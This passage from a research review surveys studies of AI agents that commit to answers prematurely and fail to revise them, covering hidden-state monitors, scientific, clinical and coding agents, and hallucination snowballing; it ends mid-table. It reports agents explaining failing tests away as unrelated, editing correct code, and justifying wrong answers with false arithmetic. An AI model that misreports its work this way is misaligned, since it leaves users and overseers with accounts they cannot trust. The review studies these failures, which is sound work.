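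Some of the simpler predictors in the same comparison have strange scores. The number of documents supplied with a question, for example, had an AUROC between 0.06 and 0.08. It is probably uninformative, because its correlation with CV in the Llama runs was only 0.04, even though an AUROC that low would normally indicate an excellent predictor that only needs reversing. Mehta and Datta do not treat it as a fair comparison, because they chose the direction of its score after seeing the results.

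The testing method could also produce such scores. In *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) examined the common practice of training a predictor on all examples but one and testing it on the one left out. Leaving out a positive example slightly lowers the share of positives in the training data. A predictor with no useful information tends to predict that share, so it scores a positive example slightly lower than a negative one. On random data, where a fair test would give 0.5, a standard predictor averaged 0.23. If Mehta and Datta tested this way, the near-zero scores may be an artifact. The same bias would usually lower the monitor's score too, so it is unlikely to explain the 0.81.

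A monitor of this kind ranks questions, and a high score doesn't mean that it can pick out a bad run. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, illustrate the difference with two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. It solved the first nine times and the second once. Suppose a predictor ignores the runs and gives every attempt at a task that task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9. Pairing each of the 10 failures with each of the 10 successes gives 100 pairs. The predictor orders 81 correctly and one incorrectly, and it ties on the 18 pairs from the same task. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is

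(81 + 18 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.90

When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared real runs of the same task by the same model, early monitors scored only 0.50 to 0.55. Hidden-state probes were also weak early in a run. In simulations with a fixed budget, stopping runs early became worthwhile only when the monitor scored about 0.84 to 0.93. Deciding which tasks should get more computation worked better than stopping runs.

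They predicted failure, whereas Mehta and Datta predicted variability, so the scores are not directly comparable. But the result favours Mehta and Datta's suggestion to collect more samples or evidence for questions on which partial runs disagree. Mehta and Datta also suggest that runs with similar hidden states could stop early, provided that a separate check confirms the answer.

### Did the runs simply read the same documents?

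Two runs that open the same page both have its text in their histories. Their hidden states will probably be similar for that reason alone, and the runs may well need a similar number of further steps. The correlation could therefore arise even if the agent has not settled on anything.

Mehta and Datta tested this by comparing the text that the runs had retrieved in steps 1 to 3. They used TF-IDF, which represents a text by its words and gives more weight to words that are rare across the collection. Similarity of the retrieved text correlated with CV at −0.63, compared with −0.35 for the hidden states. The number of documents the runs had in common, a simpler measure, correlated with CV at −0.40. Once the researchers controlled for overlap in the full text, the association between hidden states and variability disappeared.

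The hidden states may still matter, because similar documents could be a result of settling as well as a cause of similar hidden states. If the water company's agent favours the pipe works from the first step, it will search for pipe works in every run and open the same contractor's report. Controlling for the report would then hide some of the effect of the early preference. Data from ordinary runs can't separate these explanations.

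On this evidence, the text is the better choice for someone who only wants to predict how much an agent's runs will vary. It also works with commercial models whose hidden states are not available. Mehta and Datta have not yet tested their hidden-state method against existing methods that use a model's outputs to choose how many samples to collect.

### Hard questions and wrong answers

The association also depends on question difficulty. On easy questions, the correlation was about −0.5 to −0.57 at every layer beyond layer 0. On hard questions, where a warning would be most useful, it was effectively zero (−0.02) at the main layer.

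The hard group contained 44 questions because six others had no run with a usable hidden state at step 4. Those six differed from the rest in variability, since step counts can't differ much when runs are very short. Leaving them out could affect the result, but the paper does not establish why the association disappears.

Similarity between runs also doesn't reliably separate right answers from wrong ones. Mehta and Datta found that the similarity levels for questions the agent answered correctly overlapped with those for questions it answered consistently but wrongly. Ten runs that all wrongly point to the pipe works could look as settled as ten that all correctly identify the change at the treatment plant.

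Overlap between the groups does not prove that they are the same, particularly when few questions are consistently wrong. In a later experiment with more lenient scoring, the ordinary agent was consistently wrong on only four of 100 questions. Mehta and Datta propose an equivalence test, which would set in advance how large a difference matters and then check whether the true difference is smaller.

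### Telling the agent to commit

The comparisons so far don't show whether settling itself makes an agent's behaviour steadier. Mehta and Datta tried to find out by adding an instruction at step 3, after the agent had gathered some evidence. They told Llama-3.1-70B to commit to a reasoning strategy, state it and follow it through, and not to "change strategies or start over".

A second group of runs received a filler prompt of the same length, which told the agent to continue as it normally would and work at its own pace. A third group received no added text. All three groups started from the same record of earlier steps, so the documents already retrieved could not explain a difference between them at step 4. The researchers ran each version ten times on 100 HotpotQA questions.

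| | Ordinary agent | Filler prompt | Commitment prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV of step counts | 0.112 | 0.132 | 0.095 |
| Diversity of action sequences | 0.250 | 0.295 | 0.223 |
| Similarity of hidden states at step 4 | 0.922 | 0.979 | 0.995 |
| Accuracy | 92.3% | 90.2% | 90.8% |

The commitment prompt reduced the CV by 28% compared with the filler prompt and by 15% compared with the ordinary agent, which is the more relevant comparison for anyone considering using the prompt. More than half of the gap between the two prompts (0.020 of 0.037) arose because the CV was higher with the filler than for the ordinary agent. That increase was not statistically significant, but the filler invited the agent to work at its own pace, so it may not be neutral when researchers measure behaviour in steps.

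The smaller reduction also failed a stricter test of significance. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05. Making three comparisons increases the chance that one p-value falls below 0.05 by chance, so the Holm correction multiplies the smallest by three and the next by two. The difference between the commitment prompt and the filler stayed significant, with its p-value rising from 0.001 to 0.003, but the difference between the commitment prompt and the ordinary agent was no longer significant after its p-value rose from 0.044 to 0.088.

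The filler results also show a problem with using similarity to detect settling. The filler made hidden states more alike across runs than those of the ordinary agent, but the agent's behaviour became, if anything, more variable. Adding the same text to every run can therefore increase similarity without making the agent's behaviour steadier.

Accuracy was slightly lower with the commitment prompt than without any added text, and the difference between the two prompts was not significant. The agent remained consistently right on 88 of the 89 questions it had consistently answered correctly, and it stayed wrong on all four it had consistently answered wrongly. Accuracy tended to fall a little on the questions whose variability fell the most.

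Mehta and Datta advise against general use of the prompt because it can reinforce a wrong interpretation. If the water company's agent received it just after reading the calendar of works, before opening the map, the agent would be instructed to keep investigating the pipes. Ten runs with the prompt could agree more closely and still all be wrong.

They also tried to make the agent steadier by adding a direction to its hidden states, computed from the difference between questions with steady, accurate runs and questions with more variable ones. They tested this on five questions. Variability fell on two and stayed about the same or rose slightly on the other three. The edits sometimes disrupted the reasoning, and five questions are too few to establish whether the method can work.

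### Replaying the same documents

On this evidence, similar hidden states can indicate that an agent's runs have stabilized, at least on easier questions. Mehta and Datta did not measure whether the agent neglected evidence that should have changed its answer, so this similarity cannot establish that it settled too soon.

Their proposed next experiment would separate the effects of the documents and the model's reasoning by holding the retrieved documents fixed while the reasoning varied from run to run. Researchers could, for example, save the calendar of works and the complaints map from one run and supply them in the same order to nine others, whatever those runs searched for. If the runs with more similar hidden states still behaved more alike, differences in retrieval could not explain it. If the association disappeared, the original result probably came from the documents.

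Such a replay would have to handle runs in which the agent requests a document other than the one supplied. An agent that searches for the treatment plant's log and receives the contractor's report may behave oddly because the result doesn't match its request. If the saved documents determined how long each run could continue, the number of steps would also be a poor measure of behaviour, so researchers would need to compare the agent's conclusions as well.

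Even a successful replay would not detect premature commitment unless the saved documents included one that should change the answer. Researchers could supply that document after the hidden states had become similar and check whether the agent revised its answer.

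## Do agents change their minds when the evidence turns against them?

In scientific, medical and programming tasks, agents often keep an answer that evidence in their own record contradicts. This doesn't always mean they are defending the answer, because some may not recognize contrary evidence when they find it. In an experiment with simulated organisms, models nearly always dropped a wrong explanation when the prompt spelled out what each explanation predicted, but they did much worse when they had to work out the predictions themselves.

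### How often agents use what they find

Ríos-García and colleagues ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b more than 25,000 times across eight scientific domains. The tasks included running molecular simulations, planning how to synthesize a chemical, and identifying unknown ions in a solution by adding reagents and watching for changes.

To examine the reasoning, they took a balanced sample of runs and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in two passes. In the first pass, it marked what a step did:

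- **Hypothesis:** proposes an explanation.
- **Test:** checks a prediction.
- **Evidence:** gathers a result.
- **Judgment:** justifies a conclusion.
- **Update:** changes a belief.
- **Commitment:** adopts a hypothesis.

In the second pass, it linked steps that tested, used or contradicted one another. The researchers then searched these links for set patterns. If the water company's agent opened the map of complaints and no later step used it, the map would count as unused evidence. If the agent dropped the pipe works because of the map, that would count as a revision after a refutation.

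| Pattern | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| No belief updated at any point | 71% |
| Evidence gathered but not used | 68% |
| Hypothesis stated but not tested | 53% |
| Belief revised after a refutation | 26% |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

Agents updated no beliefs in 71% of runs, but some of those runs may have met no contrary evidence and so needed no revision. The study does not report how many runs met contrary evidence, so we can't tell how often agents failed to revise when they should have. Agents revised a belief after a refutation in about a quarter of all runs. That would be nearly four-fifths of the runs with contrary evidence if a third of runs met some, but only about a quarter if all of them did. Since 29% of runs contained any update, a refutation was usually the reason when agents did change a belief.

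The 68% figure has a similar limitation. It is a share of runs, not of results, so a long run can count even if the agent neglected only one minor result. The labels also depend on what the agent wrote, and an agent might use a result without mentioning it.

The labels seem fairly reliable. On a sample of 25 runs, Claude's labels agreed with human ones 95.7% of the time, and the human annotators agreed with each other 92.6% of the time. However, an expert had revised Claude's instructions until its labels matched the expert's own reading, which may have raised its agreement with the human labels.

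Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better scaffolds alone cannot fix these problems. In their statistical model of task success, the scaffold accounted for 1.5% of the explained variance, compared with 41.4% for the language model's reasoning ability and 30.1% for the task's domain and scope. But they compared only two simple scaffolds, ReAct and structured tool calling, which differ mainly in how the agent writes its actions. The 1.5% also applies to task success, not to how often agents revise their hypotheses, and the analysis of reasoning patterns used only ReAct runs. A scaffold that made agents reconsider their hypotheses might still have a larger effect.

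### Evidence that agents have but cannot interpret

Ríos-García and colleagues could not know how much each result should have changed an agent's beliefs. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) built simulated organisms for which they could calculate this. Each organism has 20 invented genes that raise or lower one another's activity, three external signals and three measurable traits. A hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity, pushes at least one trait out of its healthy range. The agent can run up to 31 experiments in which it raises, lowers or blocks gene activity or switches on signals. It must then name the fault before it can try a treatment.

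The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 3.5. On 20 organisms of medium difficulty, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both restored the healthy traits every time, but on naming the fault Opus scored only 55% and Sonnet 35%. A treatment can work without a correct diagnosis because changing another gene may compensate for the faulty one.

For 43 of the 60 organisms in the full study, a wrong explanation fitted the initial readings as well as the true one did, but an available experiment could tell the two apart. Agents ran at least one such experiment in 91% of their sessions on these organisms, yet only 30% of the diagnoses in those sessions were correct. They had time to use the result, because they ran a median of 16 more experiments after first getting such a result.

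One session looks very much like premature commitment. The agent suspected a gene called G008 early on and tested it in experiments 5 to 7. All three results matched the true fault, not a fault in G008, but the agent ran another 14 experiments and still gave G008 as its answer. Its treatment worked, so checking only the outcome would have missed the error.

However, recognizing those results as evidence against G008 required working out what a fault in G008 would do. The researchers knew how the genes were connected, but the agent had to infer the connections. An impartial reasoner with only the agent's information might also have missed the contradiction.

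Gogleva and colleagues replayed evidence from real sessions and varied the amount of help to find out where the reasoning failed. All seven models answered the same questions.

| What the model received | Task | Accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|
| One decisive result, two possible faults and what each predicts | Say which fault the result supports | 0.97–1.00 |
| The same, plus a current hypothesis that the result contradicts | Decide whether to revise it | 0.94–1.00 |
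| The full record, two possible faults and what each predicts | Say which fault the record supports | 0.88–1.00 |
| The full record and two possible faults | Say which fault the record supports | 0.51–0.74 |
| The full record only | Name the fault | 0.37–0.77 |

Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers removed the predictions. In the fourth row, the models could answer "undetermined" but did so only once in 301 answers, so a score of 0.51 is little better than guessing between the two faults. The models could find the decisive result in a long record and change their answer because of it, but they struggled to work out what each fault implied.

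This is evidence that models don't generally fail to revise, but it doesn't rule out that a model favors an answer it reached itself. The hypothesis in the second row came from the prompt. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B kept a visible answer far more often when the prompt presented it as Gemma's own.

The models did better when given the full record than in their live sessions, where accuracy on the same organisms ranged from 0.09 to 0.58. Part of the improvement may come from having no earlier diagnosis to defend. But 42 of the 43 records came from Opus 4.6, which explored more thoroughly than the weaker models, so the weaker models also had better evidence than in their own sessions.

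The models sometimes revised their answers when they shouldn't have. Gogleva and colleagues included 43 results that fitted two competing explanations about equally well. The models recognized these as uninformative only 30% to 53% of the time, and when they held a working hypothesis, they dropped it in 5 to 13 of the 43 cases. If agents revised more readily, this error could therefore become more common.

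Agents diagnosed the fault correctly in 71% of sessions when they pushed the truly faulty gene or signal both up and down, compared with 4% when they pushed it in only one direction. Testing both directions may make the cause easier to identify, but agents may also test the faulty gene or signal more thoroughly because they already suspect it.

The 91% figure also somewhat overstates how often agents had enough evidence. An experiment counted if it could rule out one competing explanation, but for some organisms no single experiment could rule them all out. Still, accuracy was also only 31% for organisms where the true fault was the only one that fitted the initial readings, so agents had difficulties beyond ruling out close competitors.

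### Knowledge that overrides the data

An agent may also be able to read the evidence and still answer from what it learned in training. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested this by editing the data behind 18 questions from BAISBench, a benchmark about gene activity in individual cells. They made three kinds of edit:

- **Harmless edits** shuffled the cells and genes and renamed labels, leaving the evidence intact.
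- **Withdrawals** removed the evidence for the benchmark's answer, for example by deleting the gene in question.
- **Reversals** made the data support a different option.

They chose a statistic for each question in advance and recalculated it on every edited file to confirm that the edit had the intended effect. Agents then answered the question using each version of the file in a separate run.

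The study includes the most recent models tested in this body of work. The table gives results for Claude models in the Claude Code scaffold and GPT models in the Codex scaffold. The last column counts a correct answer only if the agent also changed its answer or reported insufficient evidence after a withdrawal, and followed the data after a reversal.

| Model | Correct with original data | Correct with no data | Followed reversed data | Correct and responsive |
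|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

After a reversal, the Claude agents kept the benchmark's original answer in 30% of runs. Random variation between runs can't explain this, because harmless edits changed their answers no more often than rerunning the agents did.

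After evidence was withdrawn, the Claude agents still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit. In just 35% of these runs, the agents reported that the data could not support an answer, and they still gave the benchmark's answer in 84% of those cases. In one run, the agent noticed that the data lacked PECAM1, a gene that identifies cells lining blood vessels. It still chose PECAM1 because it had ruled out the other options. The multiple-choice format partly explains this, since an agent can reach the right option by elimination even when the direct evidence is gone.

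Keeping an answer after the evidence reverses can be reasonable. A biologist whose data contradicted a well-established fact might suspect a faulty file, and under Bayes' rule a strong prior belief can survive one contrary result. But a careful biologist would mention the conflict, and most runs that kept the original answer did not. Agents also changed their answers to match only 67% of the reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types.

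Zhang and Li then tested whether familiar gene names were responsible. For ten questions about genes, they replaced every name with a code in the data, the question, the options and the background. When the Claude agents had no data, the codes lowered their accuracy from 87% to 27%, close to chance, so most of what they could recall had been removed. When the agents had the original data, the codes barely changed their accuracy. The agents followed reversed data in 93% of runs with the codes, up from 58% with the real names. The GPT agents changed in the same way.

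The agents could therefore analyse the reversed data when they had no familiar answer to recall. Coded names also remove other cues about what a gene does, so Zhang and Li consider recall an important explanation but not necessarily the only one.

Recall matters less for unfamiliar problems. The Claude agents were also tested on four invented genetics problems from another benchmark, GeneBench-Pro. When the data changed, their answers changed about as often as repeated runs on the same data agreed. But accuracy was low, at 42% for Opus 5.5 and 0% for Haiku 4.5. As with the simulated organisms, the agents struggled mainly with the analysis.

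Each run in these experiments used one version of the data throughout, so agents did not have to change their minds partway through. The researchers scored the final answer. An agent that kept the familiar answer may have settled on it before opening a file, but the scores don't show when it did.

### Diagnoses that should change as results arrive

Medical cases test revision more directly, because the evidence arrives in stages. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 invented cases, nearly all involving blood cancers. Each case had three rounds, from a first outpatient visit to detailed genetic results. In each round, a model requested information one item at a time and then gave a diagnosis and treatment plan. A panel of five copies of GPT-5 Mini graded each diagnosis as correct,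 partly correct or incorrect, and its grades agreed well with a haematologist's.

Of 323 first diagnoses that were incorrect or only partly correct, 212 (65.6%) were still not fully correct in the final round. Correction rates varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its first-round errors and Claude Opus 4.6 corrected seven of eight, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected only one of 14.

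Braitsch and colleagues interpret this as anchoring on the first diagnosis. But the 65.6% includes diagnoses that improved from incorrect to partly correct, and each round required a more detailed answer than the last. Between the first and final rounds, fully incorrect diagnoses fell from 107 to 73, while partly correct ones rose from 216 to 295.

In one case, models followed the evidence and still lost credit. They correctly diagnosed a 71-year-old man with myelodysplastic syndrome, a bone marrow disorder that can develop into leukaemia. In the final round, they updated the diagnosis to acute myeloid leukaemia, as the new results required, but did not give its full subtype and risk category, so the judges marked the answer partly correct. In this case, 26 of the 29 diagnoses that began as correct counted as having deteriorated.

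Of the early diagnoses that were wrong or partly correct, 65.6% remained so, while 49.2% of the correct ones remained correct. The ratio is about 1.3, so the paper also exaggerates when it describes wrong diagnoses as persisting at nearly twice the rate of correct ones.

There is clearer evidence that models stopped gathering information too soon. They obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third, when the genetic results needed for choosing a treatment became available. A model could have requested these results by taking another turn, and they might well have changed its diagnosis. Across models, the share of information obtained had a correlation of 0.69 with overall accuracy.

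The problem was harder to see in the models' reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the reasoning of 17 models, and 91% of its assessments met the threshold for high-quality clinical reasoning. It flagged a reasoning error in only 8.8% of assessments, most often stopping the search after one plausible explanation, accepting a diagnosis too soon or anchoring on a first impression. The list of errors deliberately excluded incomplete investigation, which the study measured separately. A model could therefore reason well about the results it had and still misdiagnose the case because it never requested the decisive one.

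### Errors that coding agents do not notice

Error messages and failed tests can give a coding agent explicit evidence that it is wrong. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied how agents respond to such evidence in 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The runs came from seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people reviewed every run and decided the final labels.

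The error that eventually caused the failure came at a median of step 7, in runs with a median length of 27 steps. The most common cause, in 30.7% of runs, was an unchecked assumption. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to create a shared folder with `sudo`, a program that grants administrator rights, and got a message that `sudo` was not installed. It assumed it lacked permission and eventually built the folder in the wrong place. Continuing despite contrary evidence caused only 4.1% of the failures.

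Agents had more trouble responding to evidence after the original error. Zhao and colleagues marked the point in each failed run after which the agent never recovered. After that point, 24% of the agents mainly repaired the wrong problem, and 15% mainly repeated the same unsuccessful approach. These two groups took 68% of all the steps after that point. Failing to revise may therefore waste more effort than we would expect from how rarely it is the original cause of failure.

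In 71% of successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one mistake. Agents responded to an error signal before the point of no recovery in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs. However, the definition of that point favours the successful runs. In failed runs, it came a median of one step after the decisive error, often before visible signs of trouble appeared, so many failing agents had little chance to respond in time.

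*FeatureArc* (2026) examines coding agents that build features over several stages. After a failed stage, the agents did not notice the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those. As in the result with simulated organisms, agents often corrected an error once they had recognized it.

The same benchmark provides some of the closest evidence of agents explaining away contrary results. In 321 of 367 stages that ended with failing tests, the agent described the failure as unrelated or already present. Some of these explanations may have been true, because a project can contain tests that failed before the agent changed anything. An agent could check this by running the tests on the original code.

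Sometimes an agent never sees a result that contradicts its answer. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick on 50 bugs from open-source Python projects, running each model five times per bug. On 33 bugs, Llama 4 Maverick submitted a repair in all five runs and every repair failed the project's tests. The same happened on 19 bugs for GPT-5, seven for Claude and four for Gemini.

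One bug caused Astropy, a Python package for astronomy, to silently convert a certain kind of data to another type when a user added it to a table. The correct fix removed the conversion. Claude thought the task was to keep the conversion and add a warning, and it spent 30 to 50 steps on this in every run. GPT-5 made the same mistake in seven steps. An agent can therefore take many steps without questioning its interpretation.

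The five wrong repairs for a bug were usually much more alike than repairs for different bugs. Mehta concludes that the models repeated one misreading, as in the Astropy example. But some similarity is expected, because repairs to the same bug usually change the same part of the program, whether they are right or wrong.

In another test, Mehta applied the correct repair before the agent started but still gave it the original bug report. An agent could discover that the bug was gone by trying to reproduce it. All four models still changed the correct code in 60% to 90% of runs. Only GPT-5 often left it alone, in 40% of runs. These figures do not distinguish agents that never checked from agents that saw the bug was gone and edited the code anyway. The bug report also came from the user, so some agents may have trusted the user over the program's behaviour, which would be closer to sycophancy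 than to premature commitment.

### Repairs that the researchers tried

Ríos-García and colleagues tested whether a better start would help. They inserted steps from an earlier run into a new agent's history and replayed the tool calls, so the agent continued from the same state. In tasks with a known procedure, such as training a model to predict the properties of materials, one or two successful steps raised the success rate above the baseline.

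In chemical analysis and synthesis planning, agents improved only when they received nearly all of a successful run, up to its last one or two steps. That history already contained most of the evidence and reasoning. The experiment measured success, so the results don't show whether agents became more willing to revise their answers.

Mehta tried two instructions that applied before an agent's first edit. Under one, the agent had to state its understanding of the bug and its plan. The share of successful repairs changed little, from 65.2% to 64.8% for Claude and from 44.4% to 46.0% for GPT-5. Such a statement makes a misreading visible, but the instruction gives the agent no indication that its reading is wrong.

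The other told GPT-5 to write and run a small failing test first. Its success rate was 44.0%, almost the same as before, although the number of bugs with silent failures fell from 19 to 16. Results improved by four to six percentage points in three projects and fell by eight to ten points in two others. Average run length rose from 10.5 to 17.2 steps. A test can also reflect the agent's misreading, so that passing it only makes the wrong repair look right.

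Zhang and Li added an answer option for insufficient data. When evidence was withdrawn, this option more than halved the credit that Claude agents received for giving the benchmark's answer. It did not reduce accuracy on the original data. The option did not help when the evidence was reversed, because the data then supported a definite answer.

Zhang and Li also found that the benchmark's scoring discouraged agents from following the evidence, because it still counted the original answer as correct after the data were reversed. In nearly nine out of ten comparisons, an agent that followed the new data scored lower than one that ignored it. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol made the same error when judging the runs, even though they could read a condensed record of each one. When prompted to grade whether the answer followed from the data, they favoured the evidence-following run in more than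 70% of comparisons, but they still gave some credit to answers whose evidence Zhang and Li had removed.

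## Why do agents settle too soon?

Researchers have proposed several causes, and more than one may affect the same run. A model may treat its own earlier text as established fact. Its first guess may determine what it searches for. The request may call for an answer before the model has gathered enough evidence, and training may reward correct answers regardless of how the model reached them. Researchers have tested the first explanation best, because they could present the same error as the model's own or as someone else's. The other explanations have some experimental support, but they also rely on correlations that could have other causes.

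### Building on its own text

A language model chooses each token based on all the text so far, including its own. Once an agent has written that work on the pipes caused the brown water, it is more likely to write sentences that agree with that claim.

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) described an early version of the problem in ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4. They wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions that a model can't reliably answer in a single step, such as whether a number is prime or whether a series of flights connects two cities. Both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, before working out the answer. ChatGPT was right on 39.9% of the questions and GPT-4 on 16.6%.

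After giving a wrong answer, the models that Zhang and colleagues tested always went on to justify it. GPT-4 wrote that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but 13 × 745 is 9685. When the researchers asked about such claims in a new session, GPT-4 identified 87% of its own errors and ChatGPT identified 67%. The researchers call this pattern "hallucination snowballing", because one false statement leads to others that the model would otherwise reject.

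This result may be partly due to a difference in difficulty, since checking whether 13 divides 9677 takes less work than finding out whether 9677 is prime. Every question in a set also had the same correct answer, so a tendency to answer "No" to questions about primes would have lowered accuracy considerably.

Having models reason before they answer provides stronger evidence. When the prompt added "Let's think step by step", error rates fell to zero on one set of questions, to at most 10% on the prime number questions and to at most 30% on the flight questions. However, the instruction also gave the models more room to calculate, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from delaying the answer. In about 95% of GPT-4's remaining errors, a mistake in the reasoning still led to further mistakes.

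In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested the effect of a model's own text more directly. In one condition, a user asks what 1 + 1 is, and the model has to continue a response that the researcher has started with "The answer is 3". In the other, the same sentence appears in the user's message and the model replies to it. If the model corrects the error only when it comes from the user, a lack of knowledge can't explain why it fails to correct the error in its own response.

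The self-correction blind spot measures the difference:

1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's response / accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time after the user's error and 20% of the time after its own, its blind spot is 1 − 0.20/0.80, or 75%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open-weight models that did not use extended reasoning, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

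Tsui then tried to get the models to correct the errors. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Tsui also shifted the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B towards the values they had when the error came from the user. Larger shifts generally produced more corrections, up to a point, while shifts of the same size in a random direction mostly had little effect. Adding "Wait" barely moved the hidden states towards the user-error values, so it probably works differently.

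These experiments show that the apparent source of an error affects whether a model corrects it. But this effect may come from training rather than being inevitable when a model continues its own text. Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot. Qwen3-14B scored 11.7% on the test with its reasoning mode off and 84.3% with it on. Adding "Wait" with the mode off raised the score to 86.8%.

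Tsui attributes the difference to the models' training examples. In several common training sets of ordinary answers, the median example contained no words such as "wait", "however" or "alternatively". In two sets of reasoning records, the medians were 30 and 170, though longer texts would contain more of these words anyway. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76%. Fewer than 2% of those examples were about mathematics, yet the model became better at correcting mathematical errors, so it probably learned a general habit.

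Tsui planted the errors behind the 64.5% figure, so it does not estimate how often models miss errors in ordinary use. When Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They could therefore have corrected at least that share of their own errors, but they may have lacked the knowledge to correct many of the others.

Moving an error to the user's message also changes its position, so the model can correct it in a new reply instead of having to interrupt its own. Tsui therefore limits the conclusion to the roles in the conversation and doesn't claim that authorship alone causes the effect. Kumaran and colleagues provide some separate evidence that authorship matters. They found that Gemma kept a visible answer more often when the prompt presented it as Gemma's own. Agents fall between Tsui's two conditions, because their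 earlier conclusions appear as their own text but they can start a new reply after each observation.

### A guess that chooses the next search

An agent can weigh every document fairly and still go wrong if its guess determines which documents it reads. Suppose there are ten independent documents about the brown water. Three favour the pipe works and seven favour the treatment plant, and each is twice as likely to exist if the explanation it favours is true. An agent that starts undecided and reads all ten should end with odds for the pipe works of

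2³ / 2⁷ = 1/16

This corresponds to a belief of about 0.06. If the agent searches only for "pipe replacement" and finds the three favourable documents, it will calculate odds of 2³, or 8 to 1, and a belief of about 0.89. Its arithmetic is correct, but it has treated the three documents as a random sample. That search was likely to leave out the other seven.

This explanation doesn't require an agent to defend its answer. The agent could be willing to abandon the pipe works as soon as it met contrary evidence, but never search in a way that would find that evidence.

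Xiao and Yu came close to directly testing whether a guess steers an agent's search by introducing a guess and recording how the searches changed. A user's wrong guess kept GPT-5.6 Luna from finding much of the contrary evidence, though perhaps partly because the search tool matched words. The agents' own hypotheses had weaker effects, so there is less evidence that these steer the search. Xiao and Yu also gave agents a record of dead-end searches and found that earlier searches can steer later ones without any stated belief.

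In ordinary runs, a misleading first page of results, or a question that mentions pipes, might produce both the wrong guess and the narrow searches that follow. Shared documents created the same problem for Mehta and Datta's comparison of repeated runs. To isolate the effect of the early guess, researchers could give every agent the same first results, assign each one an initial explanation at random, and compare the searches that follow.

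### Requests that call for an answer too early

Some requests lead a model to answer before it has worked out what matters. Jo (2026) studied this in *Committed Before Reasoning* with a single question, in which a user who wants a clean car asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Jo first noticed the wrong answer in Claude Sonnet 4.5, then tested for it systematically in Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model.

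The experiment used five system prompts, with the model's extended thinking on and off. Some prompts gave the model a role, a profile saying that the car was in the user's driveway, or a required answer format called STAR, which includes a slot labelled "Action". In 210 responses, the model recommended walking 194 times, recommended driving 10 times, and made no clear recommendation 6 times. Walking was the wrong answer, so 95% of the clear recommendations were wrong.

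The table shows how often the model recommended walking in the 20 sampled responses for each combination. Another ten responses, generated at temperature zero, all recommended walking.

| System prompt | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% |
| Role | 90% | 90% |
| Role and required format | 100% | 100% |
| Role and user profile | 100% | 85% |
| Role, required format and user profile | 100% | 85% |

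Jo suggests that a format with an early slot for an action may commit the model to its answer too soon. Adding the format to the role raised wrong answers from 36 to 40 out of 40, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding it to the role and profile made no difference. The model was nearly always wrong even without the format, so the experiment could show little harm from adding it.

Extended thinking helped only slightly, although nine of the ten correct answers came with thinking on. The benefit looked larger in an early version of the experiment because responses were limited to 1,024 tokens, and many ended mid-reasoning before they could give a wrong answer. When Jo raised the limit to 4,096 tokens, most of the apparent benefit disappeared.

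The model may also have failed for a reason unrelated to answering too early. The question resembles ordinary questions about short trips, for which walking is often sensible. In one response with thinking on, the model considered the weather and the effort, briefly raised the possibility that the car was already near the car wash, and moved on. It had time to reconsider but never worked out what the car's location implied.

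Jo also used a second model, trained to answer questions about hidden states, to look for the first model's answer before it appeared in the response. Just before the recommendation, the second model output "walk" for 15 of 22 responses, including five of the six that went on to recommend driving. On unrelated text, it output "walk" 17% of the time. Jo calls these results preliminary. They suggest that walking was the first model's default, which longer reasoning occasionally overturned, but they don't show where the default came from.

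An incomplete request can also lead an agent to settle too soon. In experiments by Laban and Hayashi, a simulated user revealed a task over several messages. In one arithmetic problem, the user first asked how long it would take Jay to be ready for a snowball fight, and only later said how many snowballs he needed, how quickly he made them and how quickly they melted. A model that answered the first message had to invent those details.

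Two comparisons help to explain the lower scores. When the models received the same pieces together in one message, they kept 95.1% of their performance on the original instruction, so the rewording accounts for little of the loss. In a smaller experiment on four tasks, the user repeated all the pieces in a final message:

| Model | All pieces in one message | Pieces over several messages | Same, with all pieces repeated at the end |
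|---|---|---|---|
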